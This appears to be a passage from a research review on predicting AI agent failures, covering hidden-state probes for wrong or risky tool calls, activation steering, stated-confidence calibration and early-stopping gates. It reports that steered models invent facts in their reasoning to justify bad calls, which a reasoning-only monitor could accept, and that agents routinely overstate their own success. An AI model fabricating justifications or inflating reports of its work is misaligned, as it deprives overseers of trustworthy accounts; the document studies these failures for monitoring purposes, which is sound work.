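Wrong calls were also common in these tests. If only 1% of an agent's calls were wrong, about 15% of the calls flagged by the GPT-OSS-20B probe would be wrong, compared with 86% in the experiment.

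### A mismatch with a reference call

Both experiments count a call as wrong if it differs from a reference call. Exact matching can reject a call that would have worked, such as one that gives the location as "Sydney, Australia" where the reference has "Sydney". It can also accept a bad call if the reference is wrong, and Subramani and colleagues used references produced partly by GPT-3.5. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the dataset carry over into their labels and that it is hard to detect automatically when two different calls are equivalent.

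The labels also ignore consequences. Subramani and colleagues open with two examples of wrong calls. In one, an agent looks up Venus Williams's tennis titles instead of Serena's. In the other, an agent asked to remove one file issues a command that deletes the whole file system. A matching test counts each as one error, so a probe trained on the labels isn't trained to treat the second as worse. A correct call that does harm would match the reference and not count as an error. Most of the calls that Healy and colleagues studied were calculations, which change nothing outside the conversation.

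### Whether the task needs a tool

A probe can also read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this state to predict whether a task needs a tool. They had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. A linear probe trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

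A probe could score well on this test just by recognising hard tasks, since it includes trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented events. Within the easy, medium and hard groups, the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96. It was lowest for the medium tasks, which the models sometimes solved unaided.

The models made poor use of this information by default. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls. Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to choose the opening sentence of the model's response, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The Llama models did not consistently follow the opening sentence, so the researchers had to force the format of the reply.

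When the models were asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the call it meant to make without producing a valid one. Sun and colleagues treat this as a striking case of a signal that the model cannot express. The evidence for this is weak, because the model may have judged the need correctly and failed only at writing the call. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) offers better support, having traced individual examples and found that most errors arose when the model turned its assessment into an action. It also found that how well a linear probe can read the need for a tool depends strongly on the task, so the high probe scores may not carry over to other tasks.

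The signal is weaker in longer runs. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on recorded multi-step runs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can label a feature from the texts that activate it most. A probe using these features was 75% accurate for GPT-OSS and 71% accurate for Gemma at predicting whether the next step needed a tool. About half the steps did, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

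Such a probe could catch missed tool calls. In a replay of the test runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these. The probe also wrongly predicted that a tool was needed on 23% of the test steps that needed none. On a second benchmark, without retraining, the probe matched the reference labels on 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. Gemma's own behavior matched the labels on 88% of steps because most steps needed a tool, even though Gemma also called one on nearly every step that didn't.

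Ordinary probes on the raw hidden states were more accurate than the sparse features on the original test data. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because a reviewer can inspect the features behind a warning. However, some of the feature labels are not very informative. The strongest features for predicting whether a tool was needed included "numbers and numerical data" and, in Gemma, punctuation. When the researchers set the ten strongest GPT-OSS features to zero, the probe's prediction changed on 4 of 10 steps. This tests whether the probe relies on those features, but not whether the agent uses them to choose an action.

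### The kind of action and its risk

Tatsat and Shater trained a second probe to sort the next tool call into low, medium or high risk. Reading data was low risk, limited writing was medium, and authentication, outgoing messages and dangerous commands were high. The probe's accuracy was 90% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but always guessing "low" would have scored 89% and 87%, so the results for high-risk calls are more informative. The probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, and about 70% of its high-risk alarms were right.

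Of these experiments, this one comes closest to predicting harm. However, the researchers assigned the risk levels from groups of keywords, so the probe predicts the category of an action, not whether a particular message or command would do damage. A guard could apply the same keywords directly to the call once the agent has written it. The probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the call exists.

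In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classify requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether the request changes something in the world. They trained linear probes for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,600 requests. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. When the same models were asked to classify the requests after seeing four examples, they were right 54% to 69% of the time.

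Part of that gap arises because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the models saw only four. The wording of the requests also explains much of the probes' success. Classifiers that used only the text, without access to the model being studied, scored 83% to 86%. To separate meaning from wording, Choo and colleagues wrote 220 misleading requests, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer and so needs no live inventory data. On these requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. The hidden states therefore contained information beyond surface cues, but the probes also relied on those cues.

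The third property, whether a request would change something, matters most for irreversible actions, and the gap between the probe and the model's own answers almost disappears there. Llama 3.1 8B's probe identified such requests 99.2% of the time, and the model did so 98.0% of the time when asked. The labels followed the verb in the request, so "book" counted as a change and "find" did not. A model can easily put this distinction into words, so a developer may not need a probe for it.

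### Decisions before the reasoning starts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or program could check it for warning signs. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models decide to call a tool before they start this reasoning. They trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool from the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time.

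An accurate early prediction does not prove that the model has already decided whether to call a tool. If none of the available tools fits the request, anyone who reads the prompt can predict that a sensible model won't call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the hidden states would change the decision. They averaged the hidden states that preceded a tool call, subtracted the average of those that did not, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model ran, a technique called steering. At the greatest strength, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

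The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes. For one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and in 53 of these the reasoning contained invented facts, values or intentions. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could therefore find a plausible justification for a bad call.

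In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through. So a model's choice of whether to act may be readable at the start of its reasoning, before it has settled on which action to take, and a probe for errors in the choice of action may have to wait until later in the reasoning.

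*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's choice of tool can be read from its hidden states before it writes the call. The method averages the hidden states from a few example requests for each tool, then compares a new request's hidden state with these averages. Calls were more often wrong when the request was about equally close to two tools' averages. This measure takes less work to build than the classifiers for wrong calls because it needs no labelled failures.

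### Correct information and wrong actions

A model can hold the right information and still act badly. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure this directly, because in a grid world the true state and the best moves are known. They used probes to estimate which states the model's activations were consistent with, and inferred from its past choices how much it valued each state. Their belief-action gap is

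R = max over a′ of E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Here a is the action the model took, a′ is any available action, and V(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that results from taking a in state s. E averages over the possible states inferred from the probes. The gap is zero if the model took the best action according to its apparent beliefs and values, and grows as the chosen action falls further short of the best one.

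Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes decoded the agent's position less accurately after reasoning, so the smaller gap did not come from a more accurate representation of the grid. The gap figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's actions in new cases, even after reasoning.

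Okcu and colleagues also found that the model could describe its situation correctly and still choose badly. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction. They examined 161 moments in the reasoning when the model's preferred move changed from one of the best moves to a worse one. In 66 of them, the model answered all six questions about its current situation correctly both before and after the change. A probe that checks whether an agent has understood its situation would miss these errors. Adding the model's answers to a simpler predictor still modestly improved its forecasts of when the preferred move was about to get worse.

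A successful probe may also read information that has little influence on the action. Okcu and colleagues could predict from the last few reasoning tokens how settled the model's choice was. But steering at those tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that called the second-choice move correct worked in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly the model favored its first choice. The steering results may differ from those of the tool-call experiments because Esakkiraja and colleagues applied their vector throughout the prompt and the response, while Okcu and colleagues changed at most 12 tokens near the end.

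A monitor can use a signal in the model's activations to predict failure even if the model doesn't use that signal, because the signal only has to correlate with failure. But the correlation may not hold when the agent gets new tools or new kinds of request, and a developer can't correct the model's choice by adjusting a signal that doesn't affect it.

### When steering repairs a decision

If a probe can detect a coming error and steering can change the decision, a system could in principle correct the agent by changing its activations. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tested this for a choice between four actions: calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. A probe checks for signs of a particular error, such as calling a tool when the agent should decline. When the probe detects them, software adds a vector intended to move the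 model towards the right action.

For Phi-3.5-mini, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The probe triggered steering on 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones. Of the wrong decisions, 107 became correct, 46 changed to a different wrong action and 47 did not change. Of the correct decisions, 52 became wrong. Raising the probe's threshold did not solve this problem, because its confidence was about as high on the correct decisions that steering made wrong as on those that stayed correct.

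The same change in an agent's behavior can help or harm, depending on the request. For example, steering could make an agent ask for more information instead of searching for flights. This corrects a mistake if the user left out the departure city, but introduces one if the request was complete. If the user wants a flight's status, which the agent has no tool to look up, both searching and asking are wrong.

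Some apparent repairs were unrelated to the detected error. With Mistral 7B, the intended vector gave a net gain of 12, but random vectors averaged 29. Li and Li therefore set their criteria before a final test on three models, which compared the intended vector with 59 random ones. The intended vector beat all the random ones on every model, but only Qwen3-8B met all the criteria. On that model, steering corrected 38 of the 87 targeted errors and broke none of the 211 correct decisions. But only six of those correct decisions triggered steering, so the true rate of damage among correct decisions that trigger it could be as high as 39%. The other two models failed because the evidence of benefit was too uncertain.

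Probe accuracy poorly predicted which layers steering would work at. Li and Li found that the probe did about equally well at many middle layers, while the effect of steering fell sharply across those layers. Detecting an error and correcting it therefore need separate tests.

### Which agents a probe can monitor

Outside developers can't use these probes on some of the most capable models because they can't access the hidden states, as Subramani and colleagues note. A company that sells a closed model could run probes on its own servers and pass the scores to customers, but none of these experiments tested such a model. Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest model had 70 billion. Larger models may make fewer simple mistakes in naming tools and filling in arguments, so probes would have to detect a different mix of errors.

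Each model also needs its own probe, because two models can represent the same information differently. Healy and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their three models and left a shared one to future work. A developer who changes models therefore has to collect labelled calls again. MICE needed about 300 labelled calls to outperform the better of the recalibrated estimators. A developer can label calls to a search tool by running the agent and checking the results, but labels for irreversible actions have to come from reference calls or a simulation, because letting the agent fail would cause the harm the probe is meant to prevent.

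## Experiments that ask the model or measure its output probabilities

Developers who can't read a model's hidden states can still try to predict failure from its stated confidence, its token probabilities or repeated samples of the same call. In most experiments, the models' stated chances of success were much too high. These estimates sometimes ranked tasks or runs better than random guessing, but rarely by much.

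### Asking before and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct test, collecting estimates of P(IS), an agent's chance of completing a task. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects. The average task involved 107 lines of code in about four files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made the estimates. It could read the project but not run its tests.

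Besides the estimates before and after the work, the researchers collected another set by prompting this second agent to look for bugs in the finished patch (the proposed code change) before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
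| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The average estimates of success were all far too high. Gemini's estimates after the work averaged 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. Its estimates before the work were so close to 100% that they were of little use for ranking the tasks. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of the estimates for completed tasks were below 0.3.

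The evidence on ranking is much weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of predictions made before the work was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so the true values could be close to chance or fairly good. The best Brier scores from any of the three prompts were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. These are worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 that a predictor would have scored by always giving each model's actual success rate.

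Seeing the patch did not improve the ranking, and AUROC fell slightly for all three models, though not significantly. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. One task concerned the dark mode of qutebrowser, a web browser built on Chromium. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a Chromium setting that the agent could not look up. The estimate rose to 82% after the model saw a patch whose logic looked sound, but the patch failed.

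Asking several models did not help much either. Before work began, all three models gave the same forecast, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those forecasts were right.

### Falling confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the averages of the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs. A drop in confidence would therefore give a developer little help in deciding which runs to stop early.

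At the 75% point, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude. Only Gemini's had improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. Claude's average estimate crossed its true success rate of 27% between the second and third readings. At that point Claude would have looked well calibrated on average, although its estimates gave almost no information about which runs would fail.

### What a bug-finding prompt changes

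The bug-finding prompt reduced the calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The bug-finding prompt can help, as it did on a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. Search results were supposed to include a new identifier for each book, and the patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because the one-line change matched the way the software handled other identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the response, would leave the new field out. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. The prompt does not always work. The bug-finding reviewer still gave an 85% chance to another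 failed patch, which was meant to fix an error in a login service.

A prompt can improve calibration by lowering every estimate equally or by lowering the estimates for failed patches more, but only the second helps distinguish failed patches from successful ones. For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates by 11 percentage points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so it did little to help distinguish them.

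Recalibration can make the same correction without a new prompt. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into the success rate observed at that level. It gave GPT's ordinary estimates an ECE of 0.01, well below the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. But a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With a ranking this weak, the fitted curve is probably almost flat, giving every patch a probability close to the overall success rate of 35%.

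For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have added some information, because it lowered their estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones. The drops were 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Models choosing which tasks to accept

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same overconfidence in all the older Llama, GPT and Claude models they tested. They asked each model to estimate its chances on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Most models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Successive Claude models became less overconfident and better at ranking, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

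In a second experiment, the models decided whether to accept contracts that paid $1 for solving a coding task and charged $1 for failing. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. A model saw nine contracts in a row, along with the results of those it had accepted.

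Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most of them and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had ranked the tasks better than chance from the start, and its ranking did not improve, but it could profit from that ranking only once it turned some contracts down.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, so the bad decisions came mainly from inflated estimates. The penalty in the contracts always equalled the reward, so the experiment did not test whether the models became more cautious as the penalty grew. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which found that models kept answering hard questions even under heavy penalties.

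In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only four ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed, which improved the ranking at first, but it later rose in failing runs too. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

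Sonnet's confidence thus rose as it worked, but confidence fell in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent that read the record. Matsnev also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen. Barkan's and Kaddour's experiments also used different models and tasks, so the effect of which agent was asked remains untested.

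### Results from newer models

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, but most of the newer results show the same bias. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 (a leading open-weight model) and two 9-billion-parameter models on command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted each task 32 times, which gives a much more precise success rate than a single attempt.

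| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on OpenThoughts-TBLite | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 15 | 24 | 41 |

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on such tasks. On the easier benchmark, OpenThoughts-TBLite, this training raised the success rate by 13 points but barely changed the average prediction, which was about 80% for Qwen3.5-9B and 77% for Tmax-9B (calculated by adding each model's overestimate to its success rate). A stronger model can therefore look less overconfident mainly because it succeeds more often.

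Individual tasks show the same problem. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that involved adding authentication to a web connection. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the estimates did reflect the difference in ability. Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

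In preliminary studies for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own work after trying to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10 points. Its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, so even a self-score in the mid-80s was too low. But when the program was PHP, a large programming language, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both gave themselves about 70%, and their real scores were 7% and 14.5%, respectively. The agents scored themselves after the work, so these results don't show whether they could have predicted their scores beforehand.

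The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the problems. Part of the gap comes from the selection method, because choosing problems with high estimates favors overestimates. Still, the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve.

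### Token probabilities and repeated sampling for tool calls

These estimates all concern whole tasks, but for a single tool call, a developer can use the probabilities that the model computed while writing it. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, using 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Some requests needed several calls, and some came with functions that the model had to ignore. A response counted as correct if its syntax tree matched that of the reference answer. A syntax tree represents the structure of code and ignores details such as spacing.

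The simplest scores use only the model's most likely response. One of them adds up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities:

U = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yᵢ is the i-th token of the response. A higher U means more uncertainty. Ranking responses by U is the same as ranking them by the product of their token probabilities. Other scores take the average or use only the least likely token.

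In repeated sampling, the model writes the response ten times with some randomness. Software then groups equivalent responses and computes the entropy of the groups. Deciding whether two ordinary sentences mean the same thing usually takes another language model. For tool calls, Ye and colleagues compared syntax trees instead, so two calls with the same arguments in a different order go in the same group.

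| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 |
| Product, using only meaningful tokens | 0.78 |
| Least likely token | 0.72 |
| Average over the tokens | 0.71 |
| Ten samples, grouped by exact text | 0.72 |
| Ten samples, grouped by syntax tree | 0.74 |
| Asking the model whether its call is correct | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 |

The "meaningful" tokens are those where a different choice could make the call wrong, such as function names and argument values, but not equals signs. Restricting the product to them did not significantly improve the ranking, but it cut the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. The differences between neighboring rows are small compared with the standard error for any one model, which is about 0.03. Ten samples gave no advantage over one, and this is the clearest result.

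One of the mistakes shows why. When asked for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*, Qwen2.5-7B added `year=1882` to the call, although the function has no such argument. Its samples all contained this mistake and differed only in punctuation, so they were grouped together and the entropy was zero. The product of token probabilities was more informative, because the model had given the word `year` a slightly lower probability than most other tokens. Tool calls leave little room for variation, so ten samples often repeat the same error. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for a set of ordinary questions. Raising the randomness or taking 30 samples made repeated sampling perform as well as the single-response product on these requests, but required many times the computation.

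An AUROC of this size is useful, but many errors remain. On the hardest type of request, withholding the 30% most uncertain responses raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 responses, that means withholding about 11 wrong ones and 19 correct ones, while about 10 of the remaining 70 are still wrong. Losing that many correct responses may be acceptable for bank transfers but not for web searches.

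The scores also helped identify calls the model should not have made. When Ye and colleagues added requests that none of the available functions could satisfy, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78 over the whole set. However, all the requests were single-turn, and none of the models was among the strongest available.

### Comparing stated confidence with a step count

Lin and colleagues' survey classifies methods by what the uncertainty is about, how a method estimates it and where in the agent's work it arises. They also compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken, since a confidence score in a run with many steps can look informative just because it changes with time. At every step, agents stated the probability that the whole run would succeed. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, and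 the simulated household ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps.

| Model and tasks | Runs that succeeded | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step count | Overestimate late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 29 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 83 points |

In ALFWorld, successful runs finish early and failing runs continue towards the step limit, so the step count predicts failure fairly well. Stated confidence did much worse. On HotpotQA, most runs were short, and the two methods did about equally well for Qwen. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step count did, but the model was overconfident from the first step.

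All four configurations were overconfident late in the run, when a warning may be most needed. Qwen2.5-32B's estimates of its chances of success were about 10 points too low early in the run and 29 points too high later, so an overall average can partly hide the late overconfidence.

Llama's AUROC of 0.29 is worse than guessing, which means that failing runs tended to receive higher estimates of success than successful ones. Lin and colleagues recalibrated these estimates by fitting a curve that could take any shape that never fell. The best fit was a flat line that gave every step the same probability of success, about 11%. This reduced the calibration error to almost zero and raised the AUROC to 0.50.

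The agents also stated their confidence in each action. At the first wrong action of a run, it averaged 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama. Fewer than one in ten Llama runs and one in ten Qwen runs with such an error went on to succeed. A guard that blocked only actions with low stated confidence would probably have let most of these errors through.

### Training an agent to state its chances

Stated confidence may be poor partly because ordinary training doesn't reward accurate estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, added a reward for accurate estimates to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. At each step, the agent writes an action and a confidence from 0 to 100. During training, the agent attempts each task several times, and the outcome of each attempt is used to label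 all its steps, so nobody has to label them by hand.

The reward for a stated confidence c is

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. For an attempt with a 20% chance of success, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.8 earns 0.48.

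Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a run would succeed.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
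| Trained confidence, with those two factors removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training clearly made the stated confidence more informative. But even after training, step number and output length predicted success better than the stated confidence did in two of the three environments.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning the base rate. Failing runs are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent's confidence also ranked steps better. Over the first three steps of each run, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the share of successful runs among the most confident tenth of those steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The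 agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

The improvement came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain. In TextWorld, this within-task AUROC improved at the start of a run but not over the whole run. A developer could use the trained confidence to decide which tasks to give the agent, but it would help little in deciding which attempt at a task to stop.

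The labels also limit what the confidence can mean, because each step is labeled with the outcome of the whole attempt. Correct steps in a failed attempt count as failures, and harmful steps in a successful attempt count as successes. The evidence comes from small models, mostly one with 7 billion parameters. A version with 14 billion parameters showed a smaller gain, from 0.697 to 0.729.

### Missing information and poor reporting

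A bad estimate can mean that the model lacks the information needed to predict failure, or that it has the information but reports it badly. When estimates are too high but rank tasks well, the problem is at least partly in the reporting, and recalibration can correct it. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret because either problem could produce it.

Hathidara found evidence that a model's stated confidence can omit information about its chance of success that is present in its token probabilities. Before training, the average entropy of the token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, partly because the model had become more certain of its tokens in general, including during failing runs. In WebShop, the AUROC of the entropy score fell to 0.43. Developers who rely on token probabilities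 should therefore test them again whenever the model changes.

Other results suggest that models lack information about how similar attempts turned out. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from retrieved records of its past runs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where failed runs often show no obvious errors, this method had an average AUROC of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. Both estimates were made after the run had finished, so neither could have prevented an action.

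The two patches described earlier differ in the same way. In the Open Library task, the evidence of failure was in the project's code, and a prompt to look for bugs was enough to find it. In the qutebrowser task, the agent needed the name of a Chromium setting that it could not look up, and rewording the question would not have supplied it. An agent about to delete a folder can be in either position. If it has not checked whether a backup exists, recalibration can at best give it the average failure rate for such deletions, while looking for the backup would settle the question for that folder.

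## Predicting the failure of a whole run from its first steps

A failing agent may work for dozens of steps before anyone finds out. If a monitor could predict the failure after the first few steps, stopping the run would save the remaining computation and prevent any later harmful actions. Some researchers have predicted failure accurately from the first step, while others have found early predictions barely better than guessing. Part of this difference comes from how they score predictors, because a predictor can score well by identifying hard tasks without detecting anything wrong in a particular run.

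### Stopping runs in the first six rounds

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest early predictions in *Doomed from the Start*. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in the simulated shop WebShop and in TextCraft, where an agent crafts items from multi-step recipes. Each model made 800 runs in each environment. In each round of a run, the agent wrote an action and the environment responded. The researchers trained a linear probe for each round to predict, from the hidden state at the action's last token, whether the run would fail. They tested the probes only on tasks not in the training data.

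In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC in the first round was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the probes became accurate later. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.59 in the first round and 0.90 in the third, and the probe for Llama-3.2-3B was of little use until after the second round. For comparison, the researchers trained a predictor on the agent's token probabilities, the length of the text and the number of error messages. This predictor was barely better than guessing in the first round and became useful only in the third or fourth.

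To act on these predictions, Ruan and colleagues put a gate at each of the first six rounds. A gate stops the run if the predicted risk is above its threshold. The developer chooses a recall target, which here means the share of otherwise successful runs that should pass every gate. At a 90% target, an agent that normally completes 50% of its tasks would complete about 45%.

Using several gates makes the recall target harder to meet. If two gates each pass 98% of the runs that would succeed, together they pass 98% if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore tried 46,656 combinations of strictness settings on a separate set of runs and kept the one that saved the most tokens while beating the recall target by at least 2 percentage points.

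The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on the test runs. The "one gate" column gives the best result from a single gate.

| Environment and model | One gate, 90% target | Six gates, 90% target | Six gates, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
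| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

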